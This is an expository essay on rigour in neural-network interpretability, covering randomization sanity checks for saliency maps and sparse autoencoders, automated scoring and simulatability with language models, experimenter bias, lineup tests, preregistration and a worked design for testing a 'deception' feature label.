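Interpretations of networks can also often be checked against better outside evidence than Rorschach scores can. A valid Rorschach score could look worse than it is when compared with a psychiatric diagnosis, because the diagnosis is itself a judgement that may be wrong. If a researcher predicts that a unit will respond to a photograph, the unit's activation shows whether the prediction was right. Labels such as "deception" are harder to check, because somebody still has to decide which texts count as deceptive.

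*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found apparently meaningful brain activity. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. These methods include causal analyses, so intervening on a network is not enough by itself to avoid the problem. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative accounts of what the network computes.

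Interpretability researchers have a harder job than psychologists in one respect. The ten inkblots have not changed since 1921, so evidence about a score from one group of patients can help psychologists interpret that score in the next group. A feature label applies to one feature in one network, and a new model may have millions of other features. Researchers can't spend decades validating each label, as psychologists did with 65 Rorschach variables. They can check a random sample of labels to estimate how often a labelling method is right, but they would have to check again when they use the method on a different kind of model.

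## Explanations of random networks, and language models as readers

Researchers can test some explanations without asking anyone to read them. They apply the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights, and compare the results. If both sets of explanations look equally convincing, a person who finds meaning in them hasn't learned what training produced. Several popular methods have this problem. Researchers have also begun to replace human readers with language models, which can read far more explanations but don't always need or use them.

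### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

The experiment that Leavitt and Morcos recount comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 steps, working from the output down to the input. After each step they made new saliency maps and measured how similar these were to the originals.

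Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, stayed the same even when the whole network was random. Maps that combine guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM also stayed the same.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and the simpler gradient times input, still showed the outline of a bird after several steps. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the output, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. A viewer who looks only at where the map is bright would miss this change.

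The outline survives because of how these methods work. Gradient times input gives pixel i the score

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness and S is the network's output for the class. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so its score is zero whatever the network has learned. For a white digit on a black background, the map will always have the shape of the digit, even if the gradient is pure noise.

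Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Some of the networks' saliency maps still highlighted the digit plausibly, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake them for maps of a properly trained network.

The structure of these networks may explain why an edge detector produced such similar maps. In a small network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of clear sky but changes at the edge of a wing, so edges show up without any training. People also expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the edges, which is why Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. They didn't test this on people, and their similarity scores only approximate what looks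 alike to a person, so the experiment shows how someone could be misled but not how often people are.

### Objections to the randomization test

The main criticism is that a method can pass the test for bad reasons and fail it for good ones. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise passes easily. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B includes the factor

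(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of random dots have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A "method" that drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

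A faithful method can also fail the test. For most of the procedure, only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the upper layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues found that the output of ResNet, a network with connections that skip over layers, remained similar after they randomized a layer. They also found that guided backpropagation, which fails the randomization test, predicted how the output changes when parts of the image are blurred better than plain gradients did.

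The choice of images matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object the model had learned to name, and its maps for a random network looked different. A map can't show this kind of difference when the picture contains only one object.

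These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defense of a method whose map of an ordinary photograph stays the same when every layer is random. Even that map might be faithful, since random filters also respond to edges. But a viewer can't use it to find out what the network learned, which is usually why they are looking at it.

### The dead salmon and the random language model

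*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to people's emotions. This happened because the analysis tested thousands of small volumes of the salmon's brain separately, and with that many tests, some will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A multiple-comparison correction makes such false positives less likely by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. The simplest version divides the threshold by the number of tests.

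The salmon paper repeats the demonstration with a randomized BERT and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. It tests whether activity in each layer correlates with whether a sentence is positive or negative. Many of the correlations pass the 5% threshold, but they are weak, and a correction should remove them.

The paper's second finding came from a probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from a network's activations. A probe on the random BERT predicted the sentiment of sentences better than chance. This could be a real effect, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and words like "awful" and "wonderful" already carry sentiment. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned to recognise sentiment.

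The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many randomized ones, instead of with guessing. If T is the probe's accuracy and B is the number of randomized networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks with accuracy ≥ T) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can give a significant result. The paper used 100 for each of three tasks:

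| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Much better, even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

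The result for places shows that the test doesn't reject everything. Here, the randomized versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, kept the trained model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words when they enter the network. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. It explained about 38% after the random layers, and slightly more than that after the trained layers. So the model learns something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

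The sentiment result is not evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its later layers outperformed the randomized networks by more than its earlier layers did, but not by enough to be significant. Probing a trained network alone doesn't show how much training contributed, which is why the comparison with randomized networks is needed.

### When several explanations fit

A comparison with randomized networks catches only some errors. The salmon paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail:

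- The estimate may be unreliable, because it changes with the data or settings or because nobody corrected for multiple comparisons.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen kind may fit the network badly.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The measurement may not match the claim, as when a probe finds sentiment in the activations and somebody claims that the network computes it.

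The paper treats the third problem as the deepest, because more data of the same kind won't solve it. In its example, a tiny network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals X.

Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit, the part of the network responsible for this behavior. A standard check is to set everything outside a proposed circuit to 0 and see whether the output stays the same. A, B, and the two combined all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

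A different intervention does show which explanation is right. If the researcher keeps X at 0 and forces B to 1, the real network outputs 1, but someone who believed that only A mattered would have predicted 0. Forcing A to 1 instead rules out B alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation with both nodes.

In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. Levy and colleagues' deletion test had a similar weakness, since deleting one of two statements of the same fact may change nothing. A randomized network doesn't help with the example either, because A and B are both real parts of how the trained network works. Someone who finds A and stops looking has correctly found a sufficient circuit, but would be over-interpreting the result to call A *the* mechanism.

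### Scoring feature labels without people

Researchers usually have a language model score feature labels as well as write them. The scoring model gets a description and a set of new passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. In the version that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses, the score is the proportion of correct predictions:

score = (1/M) · Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

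Here M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if the feature is active in passage m and 0 if not, and ŷₘ is the model's prediction. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. In another version, called fuzzing, the model receives passages with certain words marked and predicts whether those words activate the feature. The original method had the model predict the strength of each activation, which takes much more computation.

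Such a score tests whether a description predicts activations, not whether the feature reflects anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomized versions of each model. They then scored 100 features per autoencoder, using Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, to write the descriptions and make the predictions.

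For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider for the smallest model, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. So the scores sometimes reflect training, but a high average score is not enough to show that the features come from training.

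One control condition helps explain why. Heap and colleagues took the trained model and replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell to about chance. In an ordinary random network, by contrast, a word such as "papers" always enters as the same vector, and the network preserves much of this structure.

A little algebra shows how. Suppose that each input x combines a few active features out of many, so that x = Dz + noise, where z lists how active each feature is and D gives each one a direction. A layer with random weights W turns this into

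Wx = (WD)z + noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can still recover them even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks also have non-linear steps, which in small simulations seemed, if anything, to make the features easier to separate. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random language models mainly preserve structure in the text or add structure of their own.

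The features themselves did differ. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an H of zero. In trained models, H rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In randomized models it stayed low, so most features responded to one or a few tokens. The average score hides this difference, because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and easy to predict.

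A follow-up randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the directions of the features or their activation patterns to random values, and found that the results were nearly as good as with full training:

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
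| Predicting known properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behavior through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The language model was trained in both cases, so its activations contained plenty for either autoencoder to pick up. The result therefore shows that the autoencoder's own training adds little to its scores on these tests, even on the last one, which involves an intervention. It doesn't show that the features are meaningless.

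Better measures seem possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features of image models with concepts that people had labelled in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. One of its measures fell almost to zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations. However, people have to label the concepts first, so a real feature would get no credit if nobody had thought to label its concept.

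### Language models in place of participants

Researchers have also automated the prediction experiments by replacing the participant with a language model, a method called automated simulatability. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) first give the language model a description of a classification task, such as guessing people's professions from short biographies. They may add an overview of the concepts that matter for each class. They then show it examples with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with an explanation of each output. Finally, the language model predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts without explanations.

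The main argument for using language models as readers is scale. ConSim covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and other settings with GPT-4o-mini, for about $7. Colin and colleagues needed 1,150 crowd workers to compare six methods on three tasks. With as many runs as ConSim had, a researcher can detect small differences that the human studies were far too small to find. Two versions of Gemini 1.5 ranked the explanation methods in almost the same order as GPT-4o-mini, with the same method first. Poché and colleagues present the use of language models as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth running, and acknowledge there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

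In ConSim, explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when the classes had their real names. The researchers suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the explanations. A September 2026 follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, investigated this with four newer models. Three gained a little from explanations, and the fourth did worse with them.

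The most telling condition gave the models only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They saw no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behavior, yet on several datasets they predicted more than 70% of its outputs. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a model that always gave the correct answer would score only 50%. To reach 70%, it has to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors:

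(0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40

The same texts are probably hard for both the models and the classifier. Balancing right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did with human participants, therefore doesn't fully remove this shortcut.

For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept relevant to dentists with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another method gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a concept that counted against the class. Most people would find the first description far more helpful, but both methods had the same average score, 0.712.

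ConSim had tried to block the shortcut by renaming the classes, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". Explanations then helped a lot. But Poché and colleagues showed in the follow-up that this version also has a loophole. They invented an explanation that only gave the real name of the predicted class. It outperformed every real method, even though it revealed that Class_0 meant surgeon and nothing about how the classifier worked.

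The follow-up doesn't prove that language models never use explanations. Gains were clearer when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The study also tested only models with up to 15 billion weights, without reasoning text. A stronger model might use explanations better, but it would also do better at the task without them.

### Do automatic readers remove human bias?

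Using language models as readers removes some sources of bias. A researcher can give a model every feature with the same instructions, hide which network each feature came from, and repeat the procedure as often as necessary. The model is also not biased towards a theory about a particular unit unless the prompt includes one.

Language models can still read too much into an example. In one of the randomized networks that Heap and colleagues studied, a feature responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Another feature responded to the letters "lat", as in "latimes" and "superlativeness", and the description covered common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives in various contexts. A person would probably have noticed the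 repeated letters. In both cases, the language model clearly attributed a concept to a network that had learned none, though a few printed examples don't show how common this mistake is.

Automatic scoring may not catch such mistakes reliably. In Heap's study, the same model wrote the descriptions and predicted activations from them, so it could make the same mistake in both steps. The task can also be too easy. Given a description such as "nouns referring to tasks or jobs", a model will correctly pick out passages with the word "tasks" if the alternatives are unrelated, just as people could choose between two extreme photographs with only a rough idea of what a unit detects.

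Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the models in the 2026 follow-up agreed on about 85% of their predictions, but they could have done so because they solved the task in the same way. Graphologists also agreed with each other, which didn't make their readings accurate. Agreement with people is a better standard, and in the GPT-4 study of self-explanations, a model judge matched human predictions only about 60% of the time. In the placebo experiment, explanations made the model readers more confident but not clearly more accurate, a pattern also seen in people.

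Researchers can check an automatic reader like any other method, by giving it input with nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that analyse data and rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly the data support a hypothesis. The agent analyses the real data many times, and its average rating has to be above 50. It also analyses versions in which noise has replaced the signal. If its ratings are just as high for the noise, its high ratings for the real data are not evidence for the hypothesis.

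## How an interpretability evaluation can guard against expectation

Giving readers pure noise is a good way to check whether they report patterns that aren't there. But the researchers' own expectations can also affect which inputs they choose, how they analyse the answers and what they count as success. A good evaluation therefore has to limit what the readers know and what the researchers can change after seeing the results.

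### Why good intentions are not enough

In the early 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave 12 psychology students five laboratory rats each and had them teach the rats to run a maze. Six students believed their rats had been bred for skill in mazes, and the other six believed theirs had been bred to be bad at them. All the rats were ordinary animals of the same strain. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged*, report that the supposedly bright rats did better from the start, while some of the supposedly dull ones would not leave the starting position.

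The students could have got this result without cheating. Those with "bright" rats said they handled them more often and more gently, so their rats may really have run better. A neural network doesn't respond to gentle handling, but a researcher can still give a favourite hypothesis an easier test, for example by using only prompts that suit it.

Expectation can change what people record even when they can't affect what they are watching. Born (2024), in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, describes an experiment in which 157 veterinary students scored the behavior of pigs in two copies of the same video, one of them mirrored and slightly altered in brightness. The students believed that one video showed pigs bred to be sociable and the other showed ordinary pigs. Although they were offered no reward for finding a difference, they recorded more friendly contact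 and less aggression when they thought the pigs were the sociable ones, with a combined effect of about 0.62 standard deviations.

Experimenters' expectations don't always affect results. In *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, Chow (1994) repeated another of Rosenthal and Fode's experiments, in which people rate photographs, and found no sign that the experimenters' expectations influenced the ratings. But a researcher can't know in advance whether expectations will affect a particular study.

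Honest researchers can also reach different conclusions because they analyse the data differently. In a 2020 study, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about risk. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably, even among teams whose maps of brain activity were very similar partway through the analysis. The data did contain a signal, since pooling the teams' results revealed significant agreement about some brain regions.

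Each team reported one analysis, and a reader of only one could not have known how much its result depended on the team's choices. Interpretability researchers have at least as much freedom. They choose the layer, the size of the autoencoder, the number of top examples to read and the activation level that counts as "active". Someone who expects a certain answer can try several reasonable options and stop at the first one that gives it.

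### Making a claim that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos warn that looking through visualizations can become a "Rorschach test for a researcher" and reinforce what the researcher already believes. They recommend being more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels. In one of their examples, a neuron responds to images of random static, but the image optimized for it may be a plain grey square. A person who trusts that image will expect the wrong things to activate the neuron.

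Their main recommendation is to make claims that a test could prove false. They show how to do this by improving one hypothesis in steps. It concerns neurons that respond selectively to a feature, such as curves:

1. Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
2. If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This could be false, but finding some is weak evidence unless we know how many to expect by chance.
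3. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should reduce accuracy.
4. If the network needs its curve neurons, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If it instead spreads curves over many neurons, removing that combined pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The final version is much more useful because it states where the damage should occur, how large it should be, and what we would see if a rival explanation were true.

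When a researcher says "this feature detects deception", they have often found a feature whose most strongly activating passages are about lying. Finding one is not surprising when there are millions of features to search.

### A study of one feature

Suppose a researcher has used a sparse autoencoder to find such a feature and wants to know whether its label is right and whether people read too much into the passages that activate it most strongly.

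The researcher first defines deception, perhaps as trying to make somebody believe something you think is false. The researcher then writes down a numerical prediction, such as that the feature will be active in at least 80% of new passages that contain deception and in at most 10% of those that don't. The prediction also has to specify how strong an activation counts as active, because otherwise the researcher could adjust the threshold later until the percentages look right.

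The new passages must include near misses, which resemble deception but don't meet the definition. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why, using the example of a translation model. In their hypothetical training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. If a neuron is active whenever the text mentions a male doctor, nobody can tell from these data whether it responds to the profession or to the gender. To find out, researchers would have to test the neuron on text about a female doctor or a man with another job.

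Lying has similar companions in ordinary text, such as the word "lie" and statements that are false. These four kinds of passage separate them:

| Passage | If the feature detects deception | If it detects words about lying | If it detects false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man back from a casino tells his wife that he was at work | Active | Inactive | Active |
| A technician explains how lie detectors work | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
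| A tour guide gives the wrong date for a battle by mistake | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| A seller misleads a buyer using only true statements | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

Many of the feature's top passages may be like the one about the casino, which doesn't show whether the feature responds to deception or to false statements. Somebody who has not seen the feature's activations should write the new passages, so they can't favour examples that will work. Two other people should independently decide whether each passage contains deception before anyone runs the model.

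The researcher can now test the label without any readers, by running the model and checking whether the prediction was right. Readers are necessary to find out what people take from the explanation, which here consists of the ten passages that activate the feature most. They receive no label and don't hear the word "deception" until the end. Software assigns each reader to one of four groups:

- The *no explanation* group learns only that the feature is active in about half of the test passages.
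- The *real* group also sees the feature's ten top passages.
- The *shuffled* group sees the ten top passages of a different feature in the same model, but thinks that they belong to the feature in question.
- The *randomized network* group sees passages from a network with random weights. The researcher has repeated the whole search in that network and picked the feature that looks most like a deception detector.

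The first three groups predict when the original feature will be active. The fourth group predicts when the randomized network's feature will be active, on test passages that activate it about half the time. Some of these passages are about deception but don't activate the feature.

Readers mark each test passage as active or inactive and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They then describe the feature in their own words before answering "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to whether it detects deception. The people who run the sessions don't know which group each reader is in.

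Born recommends assigning participants in blocks to keep groups equal in size. Here, each block would be four consecutive readers, randomly assigned one to each group. The study also needs enough readers to detect a modest gain, and many earlier experiments had too few. Blinding can't be complete, because readers without an explanation know they don't have one.

### What each comparison measures

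These invented results show how to read such a study. Hits are correct predictions of "active", and false alarms are wrong ones.

| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Average confidence | Said it detects deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 2.4 | 5% |
| Shuffled | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 3.5 | 15% |
| Real | 84% | 31% | 1.49 | 3.7 | 75% |
| Randomized network | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | 3.7 | 60% |

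As in a placebo study, comparing real with shuffled passages isolates the information in the explanation, which adds 1.49 to d′ here. But shuffled passages can mislead people, so that they score lower than the group with no explanation. That would make the real passages look more helpful than they are, so it helps to compare the real-passage group with the no-explanation group too.

To isolate the persuasive effect of the format, we compare readers' confidence when they see a shuffled explanation with their confidence when they see none. The shuffled explanations, which were irrelevant passages, raised confidence by 1.1 points. Real ones raised it by only another 0.2, so most of the increase came from having something to read.

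Over-interpretation is visible in the randomized network group. Suppose the network's feature responds only to the word "lied". People who see ten passages containing "lied" may conclude that the feature detects deception, then wrongly predict that it will be active for the man back from the casino. In this example, 60% of them said that it detects deception, compared with 5% of people who had no explanation. The 75% in the real network group is therefore poor evidence for the label, since nearly as many people applied it to a network that had learned nothing.

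The real group's d′ shows that the passages helped people predict the feature, but it also isn't evidence for the label, because the passages might help even if the feature responded to words about lying. Only the feature's activations on the near misses can show whether it does.

For a deception feature, readers may realise that shuffled passages about baking are irrelevant, but passages about secrets or fraud may contain some real information about the feature. A researcher could include both kinds and report the results separately.

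### Hiding the real picture among fakes

Statisticians have a simpler test of whether a plot shows a real pattern. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) treats the plot as a test statistic and the viewer as the statistical test. In a "lineup," named after the police procedure, the researcher simulates data with no pattern, plots them in the same way as the real data, and hides the real plot among the simulated ones. Someone who hasn't seen the real plot then picks the one that looks different.

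In *Map Line-ups*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) show six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, one drawn from real data and five from simulations in which the death rate in one place is unrelated to rates nearby. Finding the real map is evidence of a geographical pattern, but a single reader would pick it by guessing one time in six. With 20 maps, the chance falls to 1 in 20, or 0.05.

More readers can make the evidence stronger. If five people choose independently and there is no real pattern, the probability that at least three pick the real panel is

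10 × (1/20)³ × (19/20)² + 5 × (1/20)⁴ × (19/20) + (1/20)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

However, people who look at the same 20 panels may not choose independently, because they tend to find the same things striking. In the extreme case, all five always pick the same panel, so they provide no more evidence than one person, and the probability is 0.05 instead of 0.0012.

Giving each reader new noise panels helps little, because they all still see the same real panel. If that panel looks striking by chance, it will attract everyone. If all readers judge by the same standard and always pick the most striking panel, the probability is still about 0.04 with new noise panels for each reader. To make the readers' choices closer to independent, the researcher should also vary the real panel, for instance by giving each reader a heatmap of a different photograph.

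To use a lineup on saliency maps, a researcher could show readers one map from a trained network and 19 from randomized networks, all for the same photograph. If readers can't find the trained network's map, they have no good reason to treat what they see in it as something the network learned. If they can, the map differs from the random ones, but their interpretation of it may still be wrong. They might recognise it because it is smoother, and smoothness doesn't show whether the network relies on a cat's ears. Harrower's blind test of the Nuremberg records had the same limit, since even a success would not have shown which interpretation of the men was right.

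A lineup can also expose a pattern that the method created. R-bloggers' *Carl Morris Symposium on Large-Scale Data Inference (2/3)* (2012) describes a talk about a technique for finding the two-dimensional view of the data that best separates known groups. The real data separated well, but many of the fake datasets separated better. Lecture slides from CUSO (2015) show this kind of analysis with 40 measurements on each of 48 wasps of four types. With nearly as many measurements as wasps, the technique can probably find a view that separates the types even if the measurements are noise.

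Buja and colleagues also proposed a "Rorschach" protocol, in which people look at plots of pure noise before they see the real one. Wickham, Cook and colleagues explain in *Graphical inference for infovis* (2010) that the Rorschach helps analysts learn how much variation chance can produce, while the lineup tests a particular discovery. *The Rorschach protocol* documents software in which the panels are typically all noise, but the researcher can set a probability that the real data will appear among them so that viewers don't dismiss every panel.

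An interpretability researcher could label a batch of features from a randomized network before labelling those from the trained network. If the labels for the randomized network seem convincing, the researcher has reason to put less trust in equally convincing labels for the trained one.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. It limits the freedom that the 70 brain-imaging teams had. For the deception study, the plan would state the definition, the activation threshold, the main comparison between groups and the rule for excluding readers. That last rule matters because dropping the lowest scorers, as Fel and colleagues did, could remove the people who over-interpret most.

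Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that preregistration is especially important when language models replace human participants. Another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can easily try many prompts and report only the one that worked. Vaccaro tested whether language models have an anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in the opposite direction. The proposed preregistration template therefore asks for the exact model version, the full prompts and the number of prompts the researcher tried beforehand.

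In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied a tiny language model with about 104,000 weights that keeps track of nested brackets, and set four fixed numerical thresholds for a successful account of it. One required the account's predictions to have an average KL divergence from the model's (a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) below 0.0001. The result was 1.74 times that limit. Without the threshold, a number so close to zero could easily have been taken for success.

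The account met the other three thresholds, but McCann explains that it could hardly have failed to. For one, McCann compared the model's weights with an account built from those same weights. The other two required the predicted effects of interfering with part of the model to correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects. The original plan was to predict the effects with a simple gradient method. For three of five trained models, these predictions correlated negatively with the measurements, so McCann switched to integrated gradients. But here, integrated gradients equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors, so a near-perfect correlation was guaranteed.

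McCann discloses all of this and tells readers not to treat these passing results as evidence about the mechanism. When McCann used the account of one model to predict effects in separately trained models, the comparison could fail, and it did, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. A plan therefore has to specify both the calculation and the threshold, and the researcher should check beforehand that a wrong account would fail.

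### Readers who work separately

When several people interpret the same explanation, they should write down their interpretations before they talk to each other. Otherwise, the group may simply adopt the first plausible suggestion. Their agreement then has to be compared with what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the proportion of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance.

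Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, had two people independently classify 30 interpretability papers. In 57% of cases, the coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed the assumptions behind its causal claims. Chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement, so κ, which corrects for chance, was only 0.26. The coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations should count as disclosure.

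The people who classify the deception passages could easily have the same problem. If they can't agree on whether a flattering remark is deceptive, the researcher has to improve the definition before testing the feature. High agreement is necessary but, as with the graphologists, not enough.

### Changing the model to check the story

Researchers can also test an interpretation by intervening on the model. If the model uses a feature to recognise deception, suppressing that feature should make the model worse at judging whether a character is lying, but not whether the character is sad. They should write down both predictions in advance. It also helps to separately suppress other features that are equally active on the same passages, as a comparison, because almost any large disturbance may reduce performance.

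An intervention can change a network's behavior as predicted even when the explanation behind the prediction is wrong. Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which researchers altered a network's activations along a direction that seemed to represent a known feature, and the behavior changed as expected. But altering a different, perpendicular direction had the same effect, so the first result had not shown that the original direction was the one responsible. Lin and Liu want papers to state the assumptions under which an intervention would identify a mechanism. None of the ten papers they examined most closely had a section doing this, but they chose those papers deliberately and don't claim that the sample is representative.

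Finding no change is also ambiguous. One well-known neuron in a language model tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but Leavitt and Morcos cite later work in which removing it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. The neuron may still have tracked sentiment accurately while the rest of the network had the same information. Similarly, if suppressing the deception feature changes nothing, the feature may still detect deception, but the researcher can't claim that the model depends on it.

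Lee and colleagues add that interventions on features often affect several behaviors and work on some inputs but not similar ones. The deception study should therefore report how often the intervention worked and what else it changed, not only its best example.

### Objections to these controls

Researchers often discover things by looking around without a plan, and strict rules could make this harder. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, from the tests it recommends. Vaccaro's template likewise has researchers label each analysis as exploratory or confirmatory. A simple solution is to split the data, explore one part freely and keep the other for testing, although this leaves less data to explore. The controls apply once somebody presents a discovery as a fact about the model.

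Another objection is that crowd workers are not the people who use these explanations. An interpretability researcher might learn a lot from a feature's top passages even if crowd workers learn nothing, so the study should recruit the intended users before concluding that the explanation is useless. But experts won't necessarily do better. Knowledge of neural networks made no difference in Borowski's experiment, and clinical training didn't protect students from illusory correlation. Experts may also be harder to blind, because they can recognise an explanation from a randomized network or guess the hypothesis.

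Randomized networks can be too easy a comparison. A trained language model differs from a random one in many ways, so beating the random one is weak evidence for any particular claim. The salmon paper calls passing this test "a low bar" and suggests harder ones, such as randomizing a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random or using a partly trained version of the same network. Each tests something different; a partly trained network, for example, can show whether the feature was already there before the model learned much about people. For deception, I would add a simple classifier that only counts words such as "lie" and "cheat". If it predicts the feature's activations as well as the "deception" label does, the simpler description, that the feature tracks those words, is preferable.

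An explanation may help people fix a model even if it doesn't help them predict its output. Arora's participants became better at editing reviews to change BERT's output without becoming better at predicting that output. In a medical example from Lee and colleagues, a model identifies named concepts in a knee X-ray and then uses them to judge arthritis. When experts corrected the concepts, the model's judgements improved.

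This is a good reason to measure more than prediction. A debugging study could keep the four groups and have each one propose a repair, then test the repairs on new inputs. If people with real explanations produce better repairs than people with shuffled ones, the explanations are useful for debugging. But a repair can work even if the person's theory about the model is wrong, so a successful repair would not show that the feature detects deception.

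### Which safeguards researchers have tested

The best evidence for blinding comes from medicine, where some trials have had both blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) cites three analyses of such trials, which found that lack of blinding exaggerated the measured benefits of treatment by 27%, 36% and 68%. Because the patients were the same, differences between patients can't explain the exaggeration.

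Holman and colleagues also compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blinded and one not. The unblinded experiments reported effects about 27% larger on average. This is weaker evidence, because the experiments in a pair could differ in other ways, and the confidence interval ranged from almost no difference to a large one.

A study of nerve cells in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, had the same person analyse data with and without knowing which group was which. The groups differed significantly only when the person knew. But the raw measurements were not dramatically different, so a small shift may have been enough to make the difference significant.

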